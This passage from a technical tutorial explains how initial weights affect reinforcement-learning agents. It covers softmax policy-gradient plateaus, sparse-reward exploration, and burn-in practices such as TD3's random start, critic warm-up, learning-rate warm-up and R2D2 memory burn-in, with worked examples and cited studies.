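After the agent has tried an action $n$ times, the starting value $Q_0$ has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^n$ in its estimate for that action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this weight is 35% after 10 tries and 1% after 44. It stays at 100% for an action the agent has never tried, however long the agent has trained on other actions. The data in the regression model also left part of the starting weights unchanged, but that dataset was fixed, whereas here the agent's estimates affect which entries of the table receive data.

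Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5 and action B always gives a reward of 1. A greedy agent always takes the action with the higher estimated reward, and this one takes A in a tie. If both estimates start at 0, the agent takes A, raises its estimate for A to 0.05, and keeps taking A. It never tries B, so it only ever gets half the reward it could.

If both estimates start at 2 instead, which is more than either action pays, each try lowers the estimate of the action just taken, so the agent keeps switching between the two. A's estimate falls below 1 on its eleventh try, which is the agent's 47th choice overall. B's estimate never falls below 1, so the agent takes B from then on. A's estimate stays at 0.97, almost twice the true value, because the starting value still has a weight of 31% in it, but this error no longer affects the agent's behaviour.

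Random exploration can lead the pessimistic agent to switch to B. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it tries B about once in 20 choices. Its estimate of B passes 0.5 after seven tries, so it switches after about 140 choices on average.

Optimistic starting values are less dependable in a neural network because a training step on one input usually changes the outputs for others, as seen with the neural tangent kernel. Training on A can therefore lower the estimate for B before the agent has tried B.

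### A softmax policy that rarely picks the best action

Many agents learn action probabilities directly. A common way to get them is the softmax, which turns one adjustable number $\theta_a$ per action into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta_b}}.$$

Take two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the better one. The average reward is then $p$. Let the agent follow the exact slope of the average reward, so that lucky or unlucky draws play no role. The two numbers change at the rates

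$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt} = -p(1-p).$$

The softmax converts a change in $\theta_1-\theta_2$ into a change in $p$ that is $p(1-p)$ times as large, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Starting from $p_0$, the time to reach $p = 0.5$ is

$$T = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0}\right) + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

When $p_0$ is small, the term $1/(2p_0)$ dominates, so if one agent starts with a tenth as much probability on the better action as another, it needs almost ten times as long.

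If a teacher told the learner which action was correct, as in supervised learning, and the learner followed the slope of $\log p$, $p$ would grow at the rate $2p(1-p)^2$, with only one factor of $p$. Schaul and colleagues trace the extra factor in reinforcement learning to the policy generating its own data, since an action it rarely takes contributes little to the average update. They also note that if 10% of the actions are random, the signal no longer vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. In the two-action example, the agent then samples the better action with probability $0.9p + 0.05$. If it applies the usual update without correcting for the random choices, $p$ grows at the rate $2(0.9p+0.05)\,p(1-p)^2$.

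| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 0.5 from its own choices | With 10% random actions | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 43 | 4.0 |

The teacher hardly needs a good start. The agent does, although it follows the exact slope and eventually reaches the same policy.

With three actions, training can make the best action less likely for a while. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, compared two starting policies on actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The first policy, which started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for those actions, was close to the best one after 100 steps. The second, which started with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, moved towards the action with reward 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

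The update rule explains the difference. Each $\theta_a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r_a - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. In the second start $\bar r$ is 0.149, so the best action's number grows at $0.01 \times 0.851 = 0.0085$ and the second-best action's at $0.05 \times 0.751 = 0.038$. The second-best action grows over four times as fast because the policy takes it five times as often. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action has both a tiny probability and an advantage of only 0.1.

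Mei and colleagues proved that this method still reaches the best action from any start. After $t$ steps its average reward is within $1/(c^2t)$ of the best possible, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If all $K$ actions start out equally likely, the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. These guarantees assume exact slopes, and they warn that a uniform start is not sufficient when the agent has only noisy estimates. So in this idealised setting the starting policy affects how long training takes but not which action it ends at. A real run has a fixed budget, though, and one that stopped after 5,000 steps would have returned the 0.9 action.

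A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over the actions. Mei and colleagues proved that with the bonus, the distance to the final policy shrinks exponentially, but the speed still depends on the smallest action probability. In the two-action example with $p_0 = 0.001$, a bonus of strength 0.1 only shortens the time from 506 to about 320. The bonus also changes the final policy. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a bonus of the same strength leads to a policy that takes the best action only 73% of the time. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest training with the bonus first, then without it. This removes the dependence on the starting policy, but the right moment to switch depends on the gap between the best two rewards, which isn't available to the agent.

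In a second paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that gradient methods that optimise any average reward under a softmax must be sensitive to the starting weights. They call this the "softmax gravity well" and propose a different way to turn numbers into probabilities, the escort mapping, which did better in their experiments.

### Tasks with more than one situation

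A policy usually has to act well in many situations, and its weights are shared between them. Schaul and colleagues studied the smallest such case, with two situations, two actions and a different correct action in each. One weight favours the same action in both situations, so learning one answer interferes with learning the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the correct action in each situation, and write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Then

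$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2,$$

and the same holds for $J_2$ with the labels exchanged. The first term is the softmax result from above. The second is the interference.

Suppose an agent starts at $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.3$. The formula gives a change of $-0.003$ in $J_1$ and $+0.069$ in $J_2$, so the agent gets worse in the situation where it was already weaker. It starts to recover there only after it has nearly mastered the other situation, and by then $J_1$ may be so small that progress almost stops. From a balanced start at $0.2$ and $0.2$, both probabilities rise together. A long plateau is more likely when the starting abilities are more unequal. For starts with low ability in both situations, Schaul and colleagues calculated a chance of over 50% that performance initially improves in one situation while it stalls or declines in the other.

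Schaul and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time. The plateaus disappeared when the data came from uniformly random actions, when a teacher gave the correct answers, or when each situation had its own network. This is good evidence that the plateaus need both shared weights and self-generated data, but it comes from very small problems. They suspect some plateaus in Atari games have the same cause but didn't test this, and they note that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus.

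Learning can also be extremely slow from a perfectly neutral start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three actions per situation. The agent began with equal probabilities for all actions, started its episodes in every situation equally often, and followed exact slopes. It still needed at least

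$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to come within 0.07 of the best average value, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of situations, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ fixed constants. The situations form a chain, and each main one takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time that the one two places earlier took. If one took 1,000 steps, the next in that sequence would take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

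Li and colleagues designed this task to be hard, so it is weak evidence about typical tasks. But it shows that a uniform starting policy does not always prevent slow learning.

Much of the problem comes from the update rule. The natural policy gradient, which Li and colleagues describe as the basis of popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), does not scale each action's update by how often the policy takes it. In the two-action example, $p$ then grows at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the three times become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The number of steps this method needs doesn't grow with the number of situations. However, these calculations assume the agent has exact slopes, which already include the reward of every action, whereas a real agent has to take an action to find out its reward.

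### Rewards that the agent never finds

Suppose only one outcome earns a reward, and the starting policy reaches it with probability $p$ per episode. The chance of never seeing it in $N$ episodes is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance that the agent has still found no reward is 90% after 100 episodes, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant while the agent searches. This is exactly true for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, because it multiplies each update by the return, so the weights don't change if every return is zero.

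In a task with many steps, $p$ is a product of probabilities, so it is very sensitive to the starting policy. One example is a corridor with 20 junctions, each with two exits, where the agent is rewarded only if it takes the correct exit at all 20.

| Probability of a correct turn | Average number of episodes until the first reward |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91 million |
| 0.5 | 1.05 million |
| 0.6 | 27,000 |

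Two starting policies can look almost equally random at any single junction, yet one can take thousands of times as long as the other to find the reward. In 100,000 episodes, the policy that takes the correct turn with probability 0.6 at each junction will very probably find the reward and start to learn, while the policy with probability 0.4 will very probably end training with its starting weights unchanged.

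*Zero Collapse* (2026) describes training failures in a task where an agent places bids and many bids earn nothing. With ordinary Xavier starting weights and ReLU units in the hidden and output layers, most runs stayed at zero reward from the beginning. A more controlled start centred the bids on 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, where rewards were available, but some of these runs still collapsed to zero later in training. A good starting policy gives an agent useful data at first, but later updates can move it to a region where it gets no reward signal.

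### What untrained networks do

An untrained network rarely acts uniformly at random. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied networks whose output is a movement through space, with no noise added to the actions. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so after one small step the agent is in almost the same place and takes almost the same step again. If $c$ is the first step, the agent's position $s_t$ after $t$ steps satisfies

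$$|(s_t - s_0) - ct| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\delta L_a L_\pi t^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the longest possible step, $L_a$ measures how strongly an action changes the movement, and $L_\pi$ how quickly the network's output changes with position. Take steps of length 0.01, with $L_a = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.01$. After 20 steps the agent has gone a distance of 0.2, and it is at most 0.02 away from a straight line.

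An agent that returns to the same starting point after each episode would first record nearly identical journeys, unless it begins with a stretch of purely random actions. In a simulation with a wall and one narrow opening, agents controlled by a fixed random network often missed the opening. When Adamczyk drew a new random network at every step, the agent wandered diffusely and took a long time to pass through the opening. The agent explored more effectively than with either method when it kept one network for the first part of the journey and then used a new one at every step. The study used a toy environment and did not train the agent, so it shows how starting weights shape the first data but not how long the effect lasts.

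Some untrained policies already perform well. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several small networks and tested each set for 20 episodes without any learning. They used five classic control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks scored above 195 out of 200, which counts as solving the task. At a 3% success rate, finding a solution would take 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses would include at least one solution 95% of the time.

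The table gives the best average score among the networks without bias terms (constants that shift a unit's input).

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best random network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

Differences between seeds on CartPole are hard to interpret because a run may succeed because of lucky starting weights rather than learning. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial. On Pendulum, by contrast, none of tens of thousands of random networks came close to solving the task.

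Network design also affects how well random weights perform. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Without bias terms, the best 0.1% of random networks scored about −150 or better. With bias terms, the cutoff for the best 0.1% was −200, the minimum score, so almost none of those networks reached the top. An agent with bias terms would therefore see the goal far less often in its first data, even though its network can represent everything the simpler one can.

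These networks were tiny, with at most two layers of four hidden units, and their weights were much larger than starting weights usually are. The size of the weights matters less when an agent always takes the action with the largest output. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.01 doesn't change which output is largest, so the agent behaves exactly as before. If the agent instead draws its actions from a softmax, the same change makes all actions almost equally likely.

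### Choosing the first actions deliberately

For robots, the policy usually outputs the mean of a bell-shaped distribution for each motor, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The starting weights determine where the first actions are centred, how much that centre varies with the situation, and how widely the actions spread around it.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, ran the largest early test of such choices. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, mostly with PPO. For the experiment on network design, they drew 4,000 random combinations of settings per body and trained three agents with each. They compared the values of each setting by the 95th percentile of their scores, which approximates how well each value performs when all the other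 settings are tuned moderately well.

The starting policy had a surprisingly large effect. Agents learned best when their first actions were centred on zero in every situation and had a fairly small spread. Shrinking the starting weights of the policy's last layer alone raised the score on the humanoid by 66%, and Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making those weights 100 times smaller. A starting standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1, was best for every body except the hopper, which did better with a larger one.

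The scheme for drawing the random weights mattered little. Two versions of He initialisation did somewhat worse, and the other schemes performed about equally. The scale of the last layer mattered much less in the network that estimates values than in the one that chooses actions. This suggests that the starting weights mattered mainly through the first actions they produced.

The arithmetic of the last layer supports that reading. Suppose ordinary random weights in that layer give a motor a mean action of 0.8 in one posture and −0.6 in another. With weights 100 times smaller, the means are 0.008 and −0.006, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is far larger than the difference between them. Every seed then starts with nearly the same policy, although the hidden layers still differ. Shrinking the weights therefore removes most of the seed's influence on the first batch of data,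 but not on how the network changes once it has learned from that batch.

The 66% is based on a score that rewards fast learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested each agent every 100,000 steps and averaged the results over the whole run, so the score is proportional to the area under the learning curve. Two agents could both jump from 0 to 5,000 points during a run of two million steps, one after 500,000 steps and the other after 1.5 million. They would score about 3,750 and 1,250, although they would finish with equally good policies. The study is strong evidence that the starting policy affects how fast these agents learn, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage remains at the end.

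Later work on robots reaches similar recommendations. In *PolicyFlow*, Yang, Liu and Chen (2026) compared three sets of starting weights for a simulated four-legged robot: ordinary Xavier weights, Xavier weights with the last layer set to zero, and all zeros. Zeroing only the last layer did best, though this was a single comparison on one robot. Their policy uses a network to transform random noise into an action. When the last layer is zero, the network leaves the noise unchanged, so the first actions are again centred on zero and independent of the situation.

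In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) applied soft actor-critic to legged robots, with an action of zero corresponding to the robot's default posture. Their policy draws a number from a bell curve and uses the tanh function to squeeze it into the allowed range. If the bell curve starts with a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of the first actions are more than 76% of the way from zero to either limit. With 0.15, practically none are, and the robot makes small movements around its default posture. They found that the smaller value led to faster and more stable learning. Their full method matched PPO across a range of legged robots, but it also changed the action limits, the treatment of time limits and the calculation of returns, so that result doesn't show the effect of the starting standard deviation alone.

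Soft actor-critic scales its outputs to fill whatever action range the simulator declares. If that range is far larger than the joints need, even a starting policy that looks sensible produces erratic movements from the first step. Sabatini and colleagues therefore compute the action limits from each joint's range of motion. The same starting weights can produce very different first data, depending on how the software converts outputs into movements.

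A narrow start suits these walking tasks partly because the reward measures how well the robot follows a commanded speed, so even small movements provide some signal. In a task with a single distant reward, small movements around a default posture could make $p$ in $(1-p)^N$ practically zero. Centring the first actions on a standing posture, or the first bids on 10, also requires knowing beforehand where useful rewards are likely to be.

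## Burn-in periods and what they remove

Engineers who cannot choose a good starting policy can try to make the starting policy matter less. For some random processes, discarding an initial stretch, called the burn-in, provably reduces the influence of the starting point. Several training practices borrow the name or the idea, but most of them act on something other than the starting weights.

### When a process forgets its start

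A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the chances for its next move depend only on its current state. Take a chain with two states, A and B, that stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. If $p_t$ is the probability of being in A after $t$ steps, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.1\,(1-p_t) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p_t.$$

Suppose one chain starts in A and another starts in B. The 0.1 cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, so the gap between their probabilities is multiplied by 0.8 at every step. After $t$ steps the gap is $0.8^t$, which is 33% after 5 steps, 11% after 10 and about 1% after 20.

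Suppose a statistician estimates the share of time this chain spends in A by averaging over 100 steps. The estimate will be 5 percentage points higher, on average, if the chain starts in A than if it starts in B. Discarding the first 20 steps and averaging the other 80 reduces the difference to 0.07 points.

This works because the chain's rule never changes and the chain can get from either state to the other. If it could never leave A or B, its starting state would be its state at every later step. If it switched at every step, its state would still depend on where it started and whether the number of steps was odd or even. A changing rule can also preserve the effect of the start. Suppose the chain switches less and less often, with the chance of switching at step $t$ equal to $1/(2(t+1)^2)$. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 0.75 at the first step, 0.89 at the second and 0.94 at the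 third. The product of all these factors never falls below one half, so at least half of the starting difference remains however long the chain runs.

Training usually resembles the chain with the changing rule. The learning rate often falls during a run, so the weights move less and less. The weights can also get stuck, because a model that fits its data perfectly has a gradient of zero, and a REINFORCE agent that never finds a reward keeps its starting weights. A statistician averages over many steps of a chain and can drop the early ones, but an engineer keeps only the final weights, which training reached through all the earlier ones, so there are no early steps to drop. A burn-in period for training therefore has to change what happens early on, and experiments have to show whether that removes the influence of the starting weights.

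### Random actions at the start

The clearest attempt is in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm for continuous control. TD3's actor outputs one action for each situation, and during training the agent adds random noise to it with a standard deviation of 0.1. With so little noise, the actor's starting weights would largely determine the first actions.

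Fujimoto and colleagues therefore start training by choosing actions purely at random instead of using the actor, "to remove the dependency on the initial parameters of the policy". In a run of a million steps, this period lasts 10,000 steps on two of their simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Ant, and 1,000 steps on the other five tasks. The agent stores the random experience in its replay buffer, then switches to the actor's choices plus noise.

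The buffer keeps the agent's entire history, so the random share of it is easy to calculate.

| Step of the run | Random share after a 10,000-step start | Random share after a 1,000-step start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The final 1% understates how much the agent learns from this data, because early records are available for longer. TD3 draws 100 records from the buffer at each step. If training begins when the random stretch of 10,000 steps ends, the random share of all the examples drawn up to step $N$ is about

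$$\frac{10{,}000\,\ln(N/10{,}000)}{N-10{,}000}.$$

Records from the random start make up 26% of the draws over the first 100,000 steps and 4.7% over the whole run. The algorithm will draw a typical random record about 460 times, but a record from the middle of the run only about 69 times. Without the random start, the experience collected by the starting policy and its first successors would have this extra influence. The random start gives the earliest data the same distribution for every set of starting weights, so it weakens one link in the loop between policy and data.

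Whether the networks train during the random steps depends on the software. Fujimoto and colleagues describe one update after each time step and mention no pause. In the version documented in OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, actions are random until step 10,000, but updates begin after step 1,000 and average one per step. The critics therefore receive about 9,000 updates, and the actor about 4,500, before the actor chooses its first action. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, followed later code by TD3's author in using 25,000 random steps, and did not train the agent during them. In their runs, an almost untrained actor starts choosing actions at step 25,000. Its actions still reflect the starting weights, but after another 1,000 steps they make up only 4% of the buffer.

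In both versions, the updates begin from the agent's initial weights, which can still affect how fast it learns and how it generalises. OpenAI describes the trick more modestly, as a way to improve exploration at the start.

Random actions are also of little use if they rarely reach a reward. In the corridor with 20 junctions, 10,000 random steps amount to 500 attempts, with about a 0.05% chance that any of them succeeds. Almost every seed would therefore start with data that contains no rewards.

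The original experiments do not show how much the initial random actions contributed to performance, or whether they removed the dependence on the starting weights. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a package of changes to an older algorithm, DDPG, that included the new exploration method, a different network and different settings. The package raised the average return on HalfCheetah from 3,163 to 8,401 and on Walker2d from 1,521 to 2,362, but lowered it on Hopper from 1,732 to 1,062 and on Ant from 816 to 564.

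### Did the random start remove the dependence?

*How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2020) compares several schemes for drawing the starting weights, including Xavier, LeCun, Kaiming (also called He) and orthogonal initialisation. LeCun initialisation draws fairly small weights, Kaiming draws larger ones, and orthogonal initialisation uses random weight matrices whose rows or columns are at right angles to one another.

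Before training anything, they looked at what the untrained policies would do. They fed 5,000 random situations to the networks for a cart-and-pole task and averaged the resulting distribution of actions over 100 draws of the weights. The average actions varied least from situation to situation under LeCun and most under Xavier and Kaiming. How much this mattered depended on the algorithm:

- In TD3, the noise is small, so the scheme changed the distribution of first actions greatly.
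- In soft actor-critic, which starts with much more randomness, the first actions were close to uniform under most schemes. Kaiming pushed more of them to the limits of the allowed range.
- In TRPO, an on-policy method related to PPO, the policy often asked for actions beyond the limits. The environment cut these back, so most of the first actions were at the extremes whatever the scheme.

They then trained agents on six simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. For TD3, orthogonal initialisation learned fastest and finished best. Kaiming was slower on the harder tasks but finished almost as well. On the cart-and-pole task, however, some Kaiming runs learned nothing. For soft actor-critic, LeCun and orthogonal weights gave similar first actions and almost identical learning curves, and Kaiming did worse. This fits the view that starting weights matter largely through the first actions.

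Rao and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 10,000 random steps and then trained TD3 from LeCun weights. The agents learned faster and scored higher than agents with LeCun weights alone, but they did not reach the level of agents with orthogonal weights and no random start. Rao and colleagues point out that if the random start had removed the dependence on the starting weights, it should have done at least as well as the best initialisation scheme.

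At least two things could explain why the gap persisted in this experiment. When the random stretch ends, an actor with LeCun weights returns to its narrow range of actions, with only a little noise to widen it. The random data also don't change the starting weights, which may be harder to train. The result is good evidence against the claim in the TD3 paper, but the experiment compares schemes for drawing weights, not different draws from one scheme, so it doesn't measure how far two seeds would differ.

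Wider first actions helped TD3 because it adds very little randomness, leaving its network to supply most of the variety. A PPO policy adds substantial randomness, so this result is consistent with the large PPO study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, where first actions centred on zero worked better.

### Training the critic before the actor

Random actions do not remove the effect of the critic's starting weights either. The critic's ratings are arbitrary at first, so the early updates can push the actor in the wrong direction.

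Take two actions that pay 1 and 0, and suppose the untrained critic rates them at 0.2 and 0.5. An actor that trusts these ratings will shift towards the worse action. Now hold the actor fixed and let the critic learn, moving each estimate a tenth of the way to the observed reward at every try. After $n$ tries of each action, the difference between the two ratings is

$$1 - 1.3 \times 0.9^n.$$

This is $-0.3$ at the start, turns positive at the third try and reaches 0.55 after ten. Here, a short delay is enough to point the actor's first update in the right direction.

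The critic needs more care in longer episodes because many algorithms train it partly on its own estimates of later situations. Fujimoto and colleagues show that its estimate then equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of later errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. They also found that a poor critic and a changing policy make each other worse. On Hopper, the critic's estimates settled at every setting they tried when they held the policy fixed, but diverged at some of those settings when the policy learned from the critic at the same time.

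The TD3 algorithm, introduced in "Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods", updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to catch up. This delay is not a burn-in period, because it lasts throughout training. Removing it lowered the average return on Hopper from 3,305 to 2,407 and on Ant from 4,185 to 3,754, but slightly raised it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

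A critic warm-up applies the same reasoning to the start of the run:

1. Hold the actor fixed and let it collect experience.
2. Train only the critic on that experience, until its predictions stop improving.
3. Let the actor learn too.

In reinforcement learning for language models, a burn-in period for the critic is called value pre-training, and two training methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, include it. The policy starts as a capable language model, but the critic may not have been trained for its task. Engineers often copy the critic from a reward model, which learned to score finished answers, whereas the critic has to judge incomplete ones. During value pre-training, the language model writes answers but is not updated, and the critic learns to predict the final score from each point in the text. If the critic learns from the actual final scores and not from its own later estimates,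 its starting errors do not enter the training targets.

This practice reduces only the influence of the critic's starting weights. It may increase the influence of the actor's starting weights, because the critic becomes accurate for the situations that the starting policy visits and the actions it prefers, but remains unreliable elsewhere. Two agents with different starting policies would get different critics, each fitted to its own agent's policy.

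### Raising the learning rate gradually

Learning-rate warm-up is the most common of the four practices in deep learning generally. Training steps start very small and grow to full size over the first few per cent of the run. Small steps help early on because the loss is often sharply curved near the starting weights, so a step that would be safe later can overshoot there.

For example, if a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $\tfrac12 c w^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta c$, where $c$ is the curvature and $\eta$ the learning rate. When $\eta = 0.03$, a curvature of 10 gives a factor of 0.7, so $w$ shrinks towards the minimum, but a curvature of 100 gives a factor of $-2$, so $w$ doubles in size at every step.

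Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, explain warm-up by linking the curvature to the loss. They assume that the curvature at weights $w$ is at most

$$H_0 + H_1\,(f(w) - f^*),$$

where $f(w)$ is the loss, $f^*$ its lowest possible value, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. They prove that this holds for several simple kinds of network under conditions on the size or balance of the weights. The step size they derive is

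$$\eta = \frac{1}{10H_0 + 20H_1\,(f(w)-f^*)}.$$

The learning rate rises automatically as the loss falls. With both constants equal to 1, it is 0.005 when the loss is 10 above its minimum, 0.033 when the loss is 1 above, and 0.1 at the minimum.

They also prove that this schedule can beat any fixed step size that is safe for the whole class of losses. Write $\Delta$ for the starting loss minus $f^*$, and $\varepsilon$ for the error that training should reach. For losses that are steep wherever they are well above the minimum, with $\mu$ measuring the steepness, a fixed step needs at least

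$$\frac{H_1}{4\mu}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\log\Delta+1}\,\log\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

steps in the worst case. The rising schedule needs at most

$$\frac{40H_1}{\mu}\,\Delta + \frac{20H_0}{\mu}\log\frac{H_0}{2H_1\varepsilon}.$$

A bad start increases the work needed for every further gain in precision when the step is fixed, but adds work only once under the rising schedule. The constants in these two formulas are so large that the rising schedule is guaranteed an advantage only at extremely high precision, so the experiments matter more in practice.

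Alimisis and colleagues trained language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights and found that estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss early in training. In the smallest model, this phase accounted for about 20% of the total drop in loss. A common way of scaling the starting weights with network depth gave higher curvature at first, but the phase ended at the same loss for both starting schemes and for all the learning rates they tried.

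The paper also tests a simpler schedule, which multiplies the learning rate by $C/\text{loss}$ whenever the current loss is above a threshold $C$. With $C = 4$, a loss of 10 gives 40% of the full learning rate. This schedule matched a carefully tuned linear warm-up on the language models and on a small image classifier, and both schedules did better than no warm-up. Each result is an average of three runs. None of the experiments involved an agent, whose data and targets change as it learns, so the theory applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

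Learning-rate warm-up helps stabilise training by keeping the first steps small. It does not erase the starting weights, and may preserve slightly more of them. The SGD clock, which sums squared learning rates, ends about 7% lower when the rate rises linearly over the first 10% of a run and then stays constant than when it is constant throughout.

### Burn-in for an agent's memory

One practice in reinforcement learning carries the name burn-in and comes close to the Markov chain case, but it has nothing to do with starting weights. It concerns agents with a recurrent network, which keeps a set of numbers as a memory and updates them at every step:

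$$h_t = F_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory after step $t$, $s_t$ is what the agent observes and $\theta$ are the weights. When such an agent learns from its replay buffer, it replays a stretch from the middle of an old episode. The algorithm can get the starting memory state for this stretch in three ways. It can use zeros, as if the episode had just begun. It can use the state that the agent stored during the episode, although older weights produced that state and it may no longer suit the current network. Or it can first run the current network over some earlier steps to rebuild the memory, and begin learning only after those steps.

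Suppose an agent's memory is a single number, updated by $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 1$, which settles at 10. If the agent recorded the episode when the weight on $h_{t-1}$ was still 0.88, so that the stored state is 8.33, the gap between the state and 10 is multiplied by 0.9 at each step of burn-in.

| Memory at the start | Error with no burn-in | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
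| Stored | 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In this example, the stored state does better than zeros at every length, and combining it with burn-in does best. Burn-in removes less of the error when the memory lasts longer. If the weight were 0.99 instead of 0.9, two thirds of the error would remain after 40 steps. And if the agent saw the colour of a key 200 steps earlier, replaying the last 40 steps could not recover it, but a stored state might still contain it.

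The agent R2D2 uses a stored state together with burn-in. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski and colleagues studied the stale memory states that arise when the weights change between recording and replay, and arrived at their training strategy by experiment. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games and exceeded human-level performance in 52 of them. These scores are for the whole agent, so they do not measure what burn-in contributed.

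Burn-in works well here for the same reason as in the two-state chain. The weights and the sequence of observations stay fixed while the network rebuilds its memory, so the effect of the old state can fade. But the current weights produce the rebuilt memory, so it still reflects any influence the starting weights have on them. Two R2D2 agents with different seeds would each get a fresher memory but remain as different as before.

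### How long, and how to tell whether it was enough

In the two-state chain, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, so a burn-in of 21 steps brings it below 1% of its initial size. If the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the factor would be 0.98 and the same reduction would take 228 steps. A similar check for memory burn-in is to run the network over the same observations from two very different memory states and count the steps until its outputs agree.

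The natural way to test a critic warm-up is to measure the critic's error on held-out episodes from the fixed policy. Once that error stops falling, more warm-up will help little. In the loss-based schedule of Alimisis and colleagues, the loss determines when the learning rate reaches its full value, although someone still has to choose $C$.

Random actions have no such stopping point. A longer period of them samples more of the environment but uses up steps in which the agent could have acted on what it had learned. The 25,000 random steps in the later TD3 code are 2.5% of a million-step run but would be 25% of a 100,000-step run. Where random actions soon end the episode, for instance because the robot falls, extra steps mostly repeat its opening moments.

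These methods reduce dependence on the start only if they narrow the gap between agents that started differently, which a higher score alone does not show. Suppose agents from two starting schemes score 800 and 500 without a random stretch. If they score 900 and 600 with one, both have improved, but the gap is still 300. If they score 820 and 700, the gap has fallen to 120, so 40% of the dependence remains. The test therefore needs at least two deliberately different starts, each with and without the burn-in, and enough runs of each to measure the gap reliably. Rao and colleagues ran three of these four combinations for TD3, leaving out orthogonal weights with a random start. They could show that the random start had not brought LeCun weights up to the best scheme, but could not calculate how much of the gap would have remained if both had used it.

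If a gap remains, doubling the length of the burn-in is an easy next step. If the gap keeps shrinking, that suggests the original period was too short. If it stays the same, it probably comes from something burn-in doesn't change, such as the actor's own weights, and more random actions will not remove it.

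## Warm starts and resets

Random actions and a critic warm-up leave the actor's starting weights as they were. A warm start or a reset changes the weights themselves.

In the two-weight regression model, training brings the sum of the weights to 2 but leaves their difference $d$ unchanged, so the final prediction on the new input $(1,0)$ is $1 + d/2$. Ten random starts give ten different predictions. If all ten runs start from the same trained weights, say $(3,0)$, they all predict 2.5. The shared warm start makes the runs agree, but their prediction depends on the starting weights as much as before.

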